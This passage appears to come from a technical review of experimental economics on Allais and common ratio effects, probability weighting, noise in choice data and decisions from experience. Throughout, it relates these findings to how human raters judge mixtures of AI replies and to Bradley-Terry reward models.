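They estimated γ from the answers of 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and various sure amounts. The median was 0.61, which gives these weights:

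| Stated probability | 1% | 20% | 25% | 80% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.055 | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.607 | 0.912 | 1 |

A 1% chance counts as more than 5%, and an 80% chance as about 61%. The curve is steep near 0 and near 1 and fairly flat in between.

To apply it to the 3,000/4,000 pair, we also need a value for each prize. In Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate, the value of a gain grows as the amount to the power 0.88, so 4,000 is worth 1.29 times as much as 3,000. Give 3,000 a value of 1. The sure 3,000 is then worth 1 and the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.607 × 1.29 = 0.78, so the person takes the sure money. After the probabilities are divided by four, the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 0.29 and the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.261 × 1.29 = 0.34, so the person takes the gamble. Under expected utility, lowering the chance of a prize from 100% to 80% reduces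 its value by the same proportion as lowering it from 25% to 20%. With these weights, the first change reduces the value by 39% and the second by only 10%.

For lotteries with more than two outcomes, the 1992 theory applies the curve to cumulative probabilities. The top prize gets the weight w of its own probability, and each lower prize gets the amount by which w rises when its probability is added. The usual answers to the 2,400/2,500 pair then require that

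1 − w(0.99) > w(0.34) − w(0.33)

The left side is 0.088 and the right side is about 0.005, so one percentage point of probability counts more than 15 times as much near certainty as around 33%.

The formula fits these two pairs well, but with an exponent of 0.88 it fails on Allais's original questions. That exponent makes 500 million worth about four times as much as 100 million, and the formula then predicts that people take the gamble both times. It predicts Allais's answers only for someone to whom 500 million is worth less than about 1.5 times as much as 100 million. That may be realistic for life-changing sums, but it needs a different value curve from the one that fits small prizes.

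The reverse effect is a more serious problem. In the experiment where 44% of people reversed, the curve could produce their answers only if w(0.50) were greater than 1 − w(0.75) + w(0.25). The curve gives 0.42 for the first and 0.72 for the second, so it can't produce those answers for any choice of prize values. The weights for very small and very large probabilities are also uncertain. Tversky and Kahneman say that the formula fits well between 5% and 95%, and that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it.

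### Seeking certainty or avoiding zero

In all the standard questions, the sure option is also the only one that can't leave the person with nothing. People might therefore choose it to avoid a zero, not because they especially like certainty. Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues call this the zero effect, meaning that people behave differently when they can rule out a zero entirely. A very low utility for zero would not explain it, because the choices in Allais's questions contradict expected utility whatever the value of u(0). The rater with zero tolerance for one kind of harm had a preference of this sort.

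To separate the two explanations, Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues varied the shared outcome. The safer option paid the shared amount with probability 89% and $8 with probability 11%. The riskier option paid the same shared amount with probability 89%, $10 with probability 10% and nothing with probability 1%. Each participant made six choices, and the explanations imply different patterns:

| Shared amount | $0 | $5 | $8 | $10 | $16 | $20 |
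|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | risky | risky | safe | risky | risky | risky |
| Zero effect | risky | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

Someone who obeys expected utility makes the same choice all six times. Of the 96 participants, 52% did so, 14% followed the zero pattern and none followed the certainty pattern. No other pattern occurred more than three times. Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues then repeated Allais's original questions with 153 people online, adding a question with a shared prize of 8 million. Of these people, 20% followed the zero pattern and 7% the certainty pattern. Someone answering the three questions at random would match each pattern one time in eight, so only the zero pattern was more common than chance.

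This is good evidence against a liking for certainty in the strict sense, but not against probability weighting. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, the formula gives exactly the zero pattern in the six-choice experiment, because it overweights the 1% chance of the worst outcome whether or not the other option is sure.

Another test does separate zero avoidance from weighting. Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues changed either the lowest shared amount or the riskier option's worst outcome from $0 to $1. The formula implies the same choices after such a small change, but the share following the zero pattern fell from 14% to 3%. The common ratio effect also disappeared. When the lowest prize was $0, 13% of 198 people showed the effect and 7% showed the reverse, but when it was $1, 11% showed each.

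Other results fit the zero effect less well. In the version with imaginary millions, the zero pattern fell only from 20% to 13%, a difference that could easily be chance. In another test with the same 198 people, the Allais effect was absent when the lowest prize was zero and appeared when it was $1, the opposite of what zero avoidance implies. Violations also occur when every option will probably pay nothing. Tversky and Kahneman cite a finding by Drazen Prelec that most people prefer a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. When a 32% chance of $20,000 is added to both options, most people switch to the one with the $30,000 prize. Neither certainty nor avoiding zero can explain this switch, but probability weighting can, because the step from 1% to 2% counts for about five times as much as the step from 33% to 34%. The Allais effect therefore seems to come partly from avoiding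 zero and partly from a more general distortion of probabilities.

### Which features a rating task would share

The choice between a reply that is certain to be good and a mixture of 95% excellent and 5% harmful replies resembles the questions that produce the Allais effect most reliably. For the earlier rater, the good reply was nearly as valuable as the excellent one, with a utility of 0.95 against 1, much as 2,400 is 96% of 2,500. The mixture is also 19 times as likely to give an excellent reply as a harmful one. The corresponding ratio was 10 to 1 in Allais's gamble and 33 to 1 in Kahneman and Tversky's. A mixture of half excellent and half poor replies would be closer to the designs that produce the reverse effect, so a study that used only one kind of mixture could easily mislead.

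Raters' stakes are imaginary in that someone else receives the reply, and a rater's pay usually doesn't depend on what happens to that person. The stakes would seem larger on some prompts than on others, with a dangerous dose of medicine closer to Allais's millions and a clumsy sentence closer to a prize of a few dollars. If the money results carry over, raters would depart from expected utility most often on the prompts where mistakes matter most.

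The experimenter chooses how to show the probabilities. Percentages printed beside each reply match the format that strengthens both effects, while a batch of sampled replies is closer to the frequency format that weakens them. For a common ratio test, the overloaded service halves the probabilities, which is a mild change for these experiments. A harmful reply that could occur in only one conversation in a hundred would be a much stronger test.

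The worst outcome is harder to translate, because receiving no money leaves a person where they started. The closest equivalent for a user is probably an error message or a refusal. A harmful reply is worse than that, so a rater may well see it as a loss. Nearly all the experiments described here used gains, and Blavatskyy and colleagues excluded common ratio experiments with losses from their re-analysis. However, Tversky and Kahneman estimated a separate probability weighting curve for losses, with a parameter of 0.69 instead of 0.61. On that curve, a 5% chance of the harmful reply would count as about 11%.

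Whether people seek certainty or avoid the worst outcome also matters for comparing language models. Models seldom give the same reply every time, so a preference for complete certainty would rarely affect a comparison between two real models. But an aversion to any chance of a harmful reply would affect every comparison in which one model sometimes gives such replies and the other never does.

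## Noise or preference: the dispute over how to test for violations

The counts of experiments that show a common ratio effect depend on the assumption that people who obey expected utility but sometimes choose carelessly would switch equally often in both directions. A surplus of switches towards the gamble is evidence against the theory only if this is true. Several economists, including Parker Ballinger and Nathaniel Wilcox in 1997 and Graham Loomes in 2005, have shown that it may be false.

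### How noise can look like a violation

Suppose everyone in an experiment obeys expected utility and prefers the safer option to the gamble by 1.2 units of utility. The experimenter then divides every winning probability by four. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, both expected utilities also fall to a quarter of their original values, and the gap shrinks to 0.3. Everyone still prefers the safer option, but their choices are noisy, and the chance of choosing the safer option depends on the gap through the same logistic formula that reward models use.

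This gives 77% choosing the safer option in the first question and 57% in the second. If each person's mistakes on the two questions are independent, the pairs of answers divide like this:

| | Safer in second question | Gamble in second question |
|---|---|---|
| Safer in first question | 44% | 33% |
| Gamble in first question | 13% | 10% |

About 33% of people switch from the safer option to the gamble, and 13% switch the other way. With a reasonably large sample, an experimenter would report a common ratio effect, although nobody's underlying preference violates expected utility. More people switch toward the gamble because people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, and here every mistake means choosing the gamble.

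If everyone instead preferred the gamble by 1.2 units, 23% would choose the safer option in the first question and 43% in the second, which looks like the reverse effect. So the direction of the bias depends on the prizes. Past experiments have mostly used a sure amount worth 75% to 100% of the gamble's average payout, and most people took the sure amount.

A Bradley-Terry reward model applied to mixtures is this noise model. It scores each mixture by its average reward and puts the difference between the averages into the logistic formula. The earlier scores were 2 for the excellent reply, 1 for the good one and −30 for the harmful one, and an error message scores 0. The steady reply then beats the 95-to-5 mixture by 0.6, so 65% of raters should choose it. If half of all users get an error message under either system, the gap shrinks to 0.3 and the share falls to 57%. If the harmful reply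 instead scores −6, the mixture leads by 0.6, and adding the error messages raises the share choosing the steady reply from 35% to 43%. A developer who tested independence by comparing these shares would reject it in both cases, even though the raters fit the reward model perfectly.

### Noise in the comparison or in the utilities

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, argue that the logistic model adds noise to expected utility in the wrong way. It attaches a separate error to each lottery as a whole. The alternative, random expected utility, puts the errors in the utilities of the outcomes. A person may value a prize differently from one occasion to the next, but always multiplies its utility by its probability. If 77% of these utility functions favour the safer option in the first question, the same 77% favour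 it after the probabilities are divided by four, because dividing both sides of the comparison by four doesn't change which is larger. Under this model, a difference between the two shares would be a real violation of expected utility.

One of their arguments is that additive noise breaks independence on its own, because a ranking with a separate error on each lottery almost never has the form of an expected utility. Another is that additive noise predicts that people will sometimes choose options that are plainly worse. For example, nobody who prefers excellent replies to harmful ones should choose a mixture of 94% excellent and 6% harmful replies over one of 95% and 5%. But with a score of −6 for the harmful reply, the two mixtures differ by only 0.08, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 48% of raters choose the worse one, while random expected utility predicts that none do.

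Additive noise does have some empirical support, however. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues cite a large body of work in psychology and neuroscience in which people make more errors when two options are closer in value. Random expected utility does not imply this pattern for the common ratio questions. Raters' choices probably contain both kinds of noise. Two raters who disagree about how bad a harmful reply is have different utilities, while a rater who skims one of the replies makes an error in the comparison. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices treats both as comparison errors.

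### Asking for valuations instead of choices

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the problem by replacing choices with valuations in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*. For the 3,000/4,000 pair, a person would first state the sure amount that is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and then the amount that makes a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Under expected utility the two answers are the same, because both satisfy u(m) = 0.8 u(4,000). Someone with a common ratio preference gives a higher second answer. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimated curves, the answers would be about 2,300 and 3,500. If the errors in each answer average zero, noise doesn't bias the average difference, even if one question is much noisier than the other.

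McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic common ratio preference among 900 online participants. They also gave the same people paired choices, and showed that noise can produce the common ratio effect in people who don't have the preference. But individuals differed, and those whose valuations showed the preference were more likely to show the effect in their choices. The dispute is therefore more about whether violations mostly run in one direction than about whether anyone violates expected utility.

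Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that errors which average zero in utility may not average zero in money. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the amount, and the true valuation is $25 in both questions, with a utility of 5. In the first question, an error of plus or minus 1 in utility gives answers of $36 and $16, which average $26. In the second question, the probabilities are cut to a quarter, so the same error shifts the utility of the stated amount by 4, giving answers of $81 and $1, which average $41. Noise alone therefore produces what looks like a strong common ratio preference.

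They prove that some combination of curvature and noise can produce any pair of average valuations from a person who obeys expected utility. But the extreme cases need strongly curved utility. Their example is a gamble with an 80% chance of $30. With a utility exponent of 0.88, Tversky and Kahneman's estimate, noise can move the average valuation only between about $23.30 and $25.60 under their formulas. With an exponent of 0.5, the range is $19.20 to $38.40. The bias should be modest for small prizes, where utility is probably close to linear.

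In the online appendix to an earlier version of the same paper, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that averages are biased when utility is curved. They show that with the usual kind of curvature and equally large errors in both questions, the bias creates a common ratio preference where none exists, so it can't explain why they found no such preference unless it was hiding a reverse one. A second version of their test avoids the curvature problem by counting how many people give a higher amount in each question. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that this count can also be wrong if a person's errors on the two questions are correlated in certain ways.

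### When valuations are hard to form

A more basic worry is that people's valuations may be systematically wrong. In *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2026) asked 252 people to value pairs of lotteries in four ways. In one pair, the riskier lottery paid $30 with a 2% chance and the safer one paid $3 with a 20% chance. In another, the chances were 18% of $30 and 20% of $27. Whatever a person's attitude to risk, the preferred lottery should get the higher valuation in every format. The lottery with the higher average valuation was:

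| What people stated | $30 at 2% or $3 at 20% | $30 at 18% or $27 at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| An amount to win with a 20% chance | Riskier | Safer |
| An amount to win with a 50% chance | Riskier | Riskier |
| A chance of winning $30 | Safer | Riskier |
| A chance of winning $40 | Safer | Safer |

When the averages from two formats disagreed, between 53% and 73% of people also ranked the pair inconsistently. Unbiased, independent errors could make at most half of them do so. (In half of these comparisons, the excess over 50% was small enough to be chance.)

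Shubatt and Yang argue that people can't easily compare a lottery with a price when one offers a better chance and the other a bigger prize, so they give an answer near the middle of the range they find plausible. This pulls low valuations up and high ones down, and the range depends on the format.

The problem affects the earlier proposal to measure the harm of a reply by varying the odds until the rater is indifferent. A rater who is truly indifferent at a 95% chance of the excellent reply might state 85%. The step from harmful to good would then seem 5.7 times as large as the step from good to excellent, when it is actually 19 times as large.

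Differences between valuations can still be informative if both valuations are equally hard to make. In Shubatt and Yang's model, difficulty depends on the gap in utility relative to how dissimilar the options are. Cutting all the probabilities to a quarter shrinks the gap and the dissimilarity by the same factor, so the difficulty stays the same. The 2024 test therefore passes their criterion. If people obey expected utility, the two average valuations are equal even though both are distorted. A difference between them would be evidence of a violation. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that people obey expected utility, because the distortion might be hiding a real difference.

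### Comparing majorities

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer to keep using choices but change the test. Under expected utility, the usual comparison, which they call the weak test, requires the share choosing the safer option to be the same in both questions. Their strong test requires only that if at least half choose the safer option in one question, at least half do so in the other. Logistic noise can bring the share choosing the better option down towards 50% but never below it. In the worked example, 77% and 57% choose the safer option, which fails the weak test but passes the strong one. In Kahneman and Tversky's 3,000/4,000 pair, the shares are 80% and 35%, which fails both.

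The strong test compares observed majorities, so a result of 51% and 49% counts as a violation, and some violations may be due to chance. It finds the common ratio effect in 41% of the 143 past designs and the reverse effect in 7%. Blavatskyy and colleagues counted 59% and 10.5% in the same designs by testing whether significantly more people switched one way than the other. In the choices that McGranaghan and colleagues collected for the 2024 paper, the strong test finds each effect in 10% of cases.

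The main weakness of the strong test is that it can fail when people in a group have different preferences. In an example from the 2022 appendix, 60 people prefer the safer option, 30 prefer the gamble, and nobody makes a mistake in the first question, so 67% choose the safer option. After the experimenter cuts the probabilities, the 60 can no longer tell the options apart and choose at random, while the other 30 still choose the gamble. Only 33% now choose the safer option, so the majority has reversed even though nobody's preference has changed.

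If lower probabilities never make people more accurate, this explanation allows the share choosing the safer option to fall by at most half, which in the classic result means from 80% to 40% (see the appendix). Kahneman and Tversky found 35%, but with 95 participants the difference could easily be chance.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a test that allows for every such combination of people and mistakes would almost never detect a violation. They simulated 10,000 experiments, in each of which someone who weights probabilities as in prospect theory made 100 noisy choices per question. The strong test correctly rejected expected utility 9,727 times. A test that allowed for any mixture of people who choose their preferred option at least half the time rejected it 3 times.

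They also explain why the effect might be rare in the 2024 data. For one simulated person with prospect theory preferences, only 10.5% of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities produced a reversal. In the rest, the person preferred one option too strongly for the change in probabilities to reverse the choice. A rate of 10% is therefore compatible with widespread probability weighting. But this doesn't explain why the reverse effect was equally common. That finding fits better with McGranaghan and colleagues' view that there is no systematic direction.

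Testing each person separately removes the problem of mixed groups. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues showed 115 students in Zurich 18 pairs of lotteries, each 11 times, and recorded how long every choice took. They infer that a person prefers X to Y if, for every time limit, the person chose X within that limit at least as often as Y. This inference relies on the finding that people choose faster when their preference is stronger, but it doesn't require any particular utility function or distribution of noise. They could infer a preference in almost 90% of cases, and both the common ratio and the common consequence effects remained. Because they infer nothing when the condition fails, the method gives a lower bound on how many people violate expected utility. They accept the criticism of the older evidence but conclude that noise can't explain their own.

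### Where each effect appears

The newest evidence from the other side also contains clear violations, though not the ones that the classic experiments would suggest. For McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, 2,102 online participants gave valuations and then made choices. The experiment varied two numbers: p, the gamble's chance of winning, and r, the fraction to which the second question cuts the probabilities. It also included a mixture that gave the gamble with probability r and the sure amount otherwise. Across 20 combinations of p and r, the average valuations showed three patterns:

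- The common ratio preference depends mostly on r. It appears when r is small and disappears when r is 0.5 or 0.8.
- The common consequence preference depends mostly on p. It is small when p is 0.8 or 0.9, and there is a substantial reverse preference when p is low.
- People tend to like the mixture, and they like it more as either p or r falls.

Participants were on average indifferent between a sure $15 and a 50% chance of $38 (p = 0.5). Mixing the two with a 20% weight on the gamble (r = 0.2) gives a 10% chance of $38, an 80% chance of $15 and a 10% chance of nothing. Participants valued this mixture more than either option, which violates expected utility. On average, they were indifferent between the mixture and the sure $15 when the top prize was only $29.

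Participants' choices showed the same patterns as their valuations. McGranaghan and colleagues had picked prizes so that the biases from noise would roughly cancel out, with some favouring the sure amount and others the gamble, and they conclude that choices and valuations together give stronger evidence than either alone. Individual answers were much less orderly than the averages. The most common combination, a common ratio preference with a reverse common consequence preference and a liking for mixtures, made up only 15% of observations. Noise accounted for roughly half of the variation in individual valuations and more than two thirds of the variation in the differences between them.

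No leading theory predicts that combination, so they propose a new one, called upside potential. It adds a second term to expected utility:

U = EU + (chance of winning anything) × (expected value of the winnings)

In the simplest version, where money counts at face value, U is the average payout multiplied by one plus the chance of winning. A sure $15 has a value of 15 × 2 = 30, and a 50% chance of $40 has a value of 20 × 1.5 = 30. A mixture with a 20% chance of the gamble and an 80% chance of the sure $15 pays $16 on average and wins 90% of the time, so its value is 16 × 1.9 = 30.4. The mixture has a higher value than either option because it wins more often than the gamble and pays more on average than the sure $15.

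The general model allows 7 of the 13 combinations of preferences that are possible without contradiction, and these cover an estimated 81% of preferences after removing noise. But McGranaghan and colleagues designed the model to fit these data and haven't yet tested it on new data. The model also doesn't easily explain common ratio effects between options of equal average value. To apply it to AI responses, someone would have to decide which replies count as winning, and it has no term for an outcome worse than nothing.

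The results do help in designing a test. If we treat the harmful reply as equivalent to winning nothing, the 95-to-5 mixture has a p of 0.95, and the overloaded service that fails half the time has an r of 0.5. At that r, the money experiments found no common ratio preference. A service that worked only one time in ten would be a better test. Sending a tenth of traffic to a new model corresponds to the mixture with an r of 0.1. A preference for such mixtures would be easier to detect if the new model failed half the time than if it failed 5% of the time.

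### A test for raters

For rating data, the best method is to have each rater make the same choice several times and use that rater's majority choice. Raters already compare pairs of replies, so they wouldn't have to give a new kind of answer. The strong test stays valid under Bradley-Terry noise, but the weak test would reject independence even for raters who fit the reward model exactly. Developers usually pool many raters with different tastes, so a reversed majority in the pooled data could reflect the mix of people rather than any one rater's preferences. Existing preference datasets can't settle this, because they rarely repeat a comparison and contain no mixtures.

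A bare majority from a few repetitions isn't enough to show a violation. In the worked example, a person who sees each question 11 times has about a 31% chance of choosing the gamble more often than the safer option in the second question purely by chance. The remedy is to require a clear majority in both questions, such as 9 out of 11 for the safer option in the first and 9 out of 11 for the gamble in the second. Logistic noise would produce that result in at most 3.3% of raters who obey expected utility, provided their errors are independent across repetitions.

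That condition is harder to meet with text than with money. A rater who remembers a pair of replies may repeat the first verdict, which makes a passing error look like a firm preference. Spacing out the repetitions would help, as would rewording the replies without changing their quality. Response times would be less useful than in the Zurich experiment, since they would depend heavily on how much of the text the rater reread.

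Paired valuations could serve as a check if raters stated probabilities instead of amounts of money. The rater would state the probability that makes the gamble as good as the steady reply, then do the same for a service that usually returns an error message. Under expected utility, a mixture's value is linear in this probability, so the objection about curved utility doesn't apply. Shubatt and Yang's condition also holds, because the added error messages don't change the difficulty. But stated probabilities can't exceed 100%, so if the true answer is 95%, large errors can only be downward and the noisier question will have the lower average. Valuations would therefore work best when the rater is indifferent at a probability of roughly 50%, and repeated choices are safer for rare failures.

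## How the mixture is shown: two-stage draws, stated odds, samples and repeated play

A test with repeated choices still has to display the mixture, and people often choose differently when the same probabilities are presented in another form. Tversky and Kahneman showed this in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) by giving three versions of one choice to three groups of students. One participant in ten played for real money.

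| What the group saw | People | Chose the $30 option | Chose the $45 option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 for certain, or an 80% chance of $45 | 77 | 78% | 22% |
| A game that ends with nothing 75% of the time and otherwise pays either $30 for certain or $45 with an 80% chance | 85 | 74% | 26% |
| A 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $45 | 81 | 42% | 58% |

Players of the two-stage game had to choose before they knew whether they would reach the second stage. Their overall odds were the same as in the bottom row, since 25% × 80% = 20%, but they chose almost as if the first stage did not exist. In their 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky called this isolation, meaning that people ignore what the options have in common and compare the rest. The $30 then feels certain, although the player has only a 25% chance of getting it.

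People who show isolation choose as independence requires, because a first stage that both options share doesn't change their choice. But they break reduction, the rule that a compound lottery is equivalent to the one-stage lottery with the probabilities multiplied out. Expected utility needs both rules. Someone who takes the sure $30 in the top row and the 20% chance of $45 in the bottom row must break at least one of them, and the middle row suggests that it is usually reduction.

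The dispute about noise affects this comparison less than it affects the usual common ratio test. If errors depend only on the gap in expected utility, they should be equally common in the two lower rows, where the odds are identical. But the plain list could confuse people more. That could lower the share from 74% to about 50%, and 34 out of 81 people is not reliably below half. So the result clearly shows that the display matters, but is weaker evidence that the underlying preference reverses.

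Isolation also affects how people see protection from harm. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein of an imaginary vaccine that cuts the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when it fully protected against one of two equally common virus strains than when it worked in half of all cases. Safety filters can be described in the same two ways. One filter might remove all dangerous medical advice, which makes up half of a model's harmful replies, while another catches half of the harmful replies of every kind. If the harms are equally bad, both filters leave the same risk, but raters would probably prefer the one that removes a whole category.

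Differences in mental effort may also explain why results vary between displays. Blavatskyy and colleagues suggest that compound and frequency displays make the Allais questions easier, which would reduce all kinds of mistakes. The results from John Conlisk's three-step version fit this idea, since the total share of inconsistent answers fell from about 50% to 28%. They also fit isolation, because the steps separated what the options shared from what they did not.

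### Valuing a compound lottery by itself

Isolation can occur only when two options share a stage. People who value a single compound lottery have no shared stage to cancel, so they have to combine the stages in some other way. In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Yoram Halevy (2007) asked people to price bets on the colour of a ball drawn from urns that each held ten balls, each red or black. One urn held five of each colour. For another, a random draw set the number of red balls anywhere from 0 to 10. A third was entirely red or entirely black, with equal chances. All three bets win half the time, so a person who reduces compound lotteries should give them the same price. Only 23 of 142 participants did so.

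Halevy also included an urn without telling participants its mix of colours. Of the 23 people who reduced the compound lotteries, 22 priced a bet on this urn the same as the one with five balls of each colour, while only 6 of the other 119 did. So most people who disliked not knowing the odds also treated two-stage odds differently from one-stage odds. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, found a much weaker link, but also found that people value compound lotteries differently from simple ones. Their participants disliked the compound version more as the overall chance of winning rose. If this carries over to text, a two-stage description would hurt a system's ratings most when the system nearly always works.

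The number of choices people make also matters. In *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities*, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2015) gave some participants a single choice and paid them for it. Others made 40 choices, and a random draw decided which one was paid. Only the people with many choices violated reduction. The random draw adds another stage to every lottery, so the method of payment may have caused the violations. Raters make many choices but seldom receive the outcome of any of them, so it is unclear which group they resemble more.

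### The same patterns without risk

Multiplying the probabilities across two stages takes effort, and so does working out what any lottery is worth. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested whether this difficulty alone could produce the patterns that economists attribute to probability weighting. Participants saw a description of 100 boxes, for example 90 that contained $25 and 10 that contained nothing. In the lottery version, they received the contents of one random box. In the other version, called a mirror, they received the total in all the boxes divided by 100. The mirror in this example pays $22.50, so anyone who values it at another amount is making a mistake.

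In the main experiment, 184 people valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors. In both, they overvalued 10% and 25% chances of a gain and undervalued 75% and 90% chances, as probability weighting implies. For losses, they also gave too much weight to low percentages and too little to high ones in both versions. Across these tasks, the pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. People who showed it strongly in one usually showed it strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62, and only 14% showed it in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a taste or distaste for risk is a systematic mistake in valuing complicated objects.

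Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues argue in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* (2025) that the experiment mainly measured confusion. Three quarters of participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median person valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants gave incoherent values, such as a higher value for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance. In earlier experiments, about 3% did.

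Confused answers can look like probability weighting because they tend towards the middle of the scale. Suppose four fifths of people value a mirror correctly and the rest pick an amount between $0 and $25 at random. On average, people then value the 10% mirror at $4.50 instead of $2.50, and the 90% mirror at $20.50 instead of $22.50. The median stays correct in both cases.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the median hides a real tendency. Among people who made no comprehension mistakes, the average values of mirrors still deviated in the direction of prospect theory, and about 75% of individual deviations were in that direction. The values of lotteries and mirrors remained strongly correlated. Oprea designed the questions to teach the rules, and errors fell as participants received feedback, so a single early mistake is poor evidence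 of lasting confusion.

The 75% figure isn't conclusive, though, because if people picked amounts at random, between 75% and 90% of their deviations on the four gain tasks would also go in that direction, since there is more room on that side of the correct value. The correlation could also arise because careless people would be careless with both lotteries and mirrors. Oprea's strongest point is that the experiment never required identical behaviour with lotteries and mirrors, only related mistakes. The critics' strongest point is that people who understood the task best valued mirrors correctly more often than they valued lotteries at their average payout, which suggests that risk itself affects choices.

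Two later experiments replaced valuations with simple choices, where random answers pull the results towards 50% instead of producing a pattern that looks like prospect theory. Oprea reports that Ferdinand Vieider found nearly identical choices for lotteries and mirrors, but Simonsohn reports that George Wu found large differences.

A study of raters could include its own version of a mirror. One group would judge a batch of 20 replies knowing that a single user will receive one of them at random. Another would judge the same batch knowing that 20 users will each receive a different reply. In the second case, all 20 replies are certain to be delivered, so if both groups undervalued a batch with 19 excellent replies and one harmful one, risk to a single user couldn't be the whole explanation. Unlike Oprea's mirrors, this batch has no objectively correct value, since a rater may reasonably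 care how benefits and harms are distributed across users. The comparison could therefore separate risk from other causes but couldn't prove that raters were making a mistake.

### Reading the odds or sampling them

Raters shown a batch of replies can learn the odds from examples. Psychologists call choices made this way decisions from experience, and choices made from stated odds decisions from description. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two in 100 students, with 25 seeing each problem in each form. Half the students read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could click either one as often as they liked, seeing one random outcome per click. They then made a single choice for real money, at two cents a point.

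| Safer option | Riskier option | Chose riskier after reading | Chose riskier after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points for certain | 80% chance of 4 | 36% | 88% |
| 25% chance of 3 | 20% chance of 4 | 64% | 44% |
| 3 points for certain | 10% chance of 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 25% chance of 3 | 2.5% chance of 32 | 64% | 12% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 72% | 44% |

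The top two rows have the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's 3,000/4,000 pair. When the gamble's chances fell, it became more popular among students who read the odds, which is the usual common ratio effect, but less popular among those who sampled. The loss problem with a 10% chance of losing 32 is the closest to a rare harmful reply, and sampling doubled the share of people who accepted that risk.

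Much of this reversal comes from what the students happened to see. They took a median of 15 samples per problem, about seven from each button, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its true rate implied. In the problem with the large rare loss, all 12 students who saw too few losses took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw the expected number or more. Recent samples also counted for more. The average payoffs in the second half of each student's samples predicted 75% of final choices, and those in the first half predicted 59%. This further reduces the influence of rare events, which are less likely than common ones to be among the last few samples.

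Raters who see random batches of replies face the same problem. With the 95-to-5 mixture, a batch of 10 replies has about a 60% chance of missing the harmful reply, and a batch of 20 still has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰). A batch of 10 also can't show a 5% failure rate, because a single failure makes the rate 10%.

This can mislead even a rater who obeys expected utility. Suppose raters give the harmful reply a utility of −30, as in the earlier example, so they should prefer the steady reply. Suppose they also treat the batch as an accurate picture of the system. One harmful reply in a batch of 10 or 20 is enough to make them reject the mixture, but 60% of raters with a batch of 10 see only excellent replies and choose it. In batches of up to 13 replies, most raters see no harmful reply, so the majority picks the mixture however bad the harmful reply is.

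The error comes from using each rater's choice. If raters instead scored the batches and the developer averaged the scores over many batches, good and bad luck would cancel out, at least for raters whose scores equal the average utility of the replies they see. The developer could also fix the contents so that every batch of 20 has exactly 19 excellent replies and one harmful one.

Fixing the contents of the sample may not remove the whole difference between reading the odds and sampling. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. When people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in about a third of cases. Choice shares after reading and after sampling differed by 9.7 percentage points on average.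 In experiments that reduced or eliminated sampling error, estimates of the gap ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points. Wulff and colleagues also analyzed only the cases where people had seen roughly the true proportions, and found that a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data. Researchers still dispute whether people in such cases underweight rare events or only overweight them less than when they read the odds.

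The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, but almost zero on the same measure when both were risky. That measure uses only the rarest outcome, so it can hide part of the effect when both options contain a rare event. A measure based on prospect theory still found a gap between risky options, though a smaller one. The display should therefore matter more when raters compare a steady reply with a mixture than when they compare two real models that both sometimes fail. In either case, a batch of samples may contain none of the failures.

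### One play or many

In all of these choices, people play the gamble once. A deployed model answers many times, so its developer is more like someone who chooses a gamble and then has to play it thousands of times.

People often accept risks over many plays that they would refuse once. In the economist Paul Samuelson's famous example, someone declines an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but would accept 100 such bets. The 100 bets pay $5,000 on average, with less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing money overall. Several early studies also found that common ratio effects disappeared when people chose for 5, 10 or 100 plays at once.

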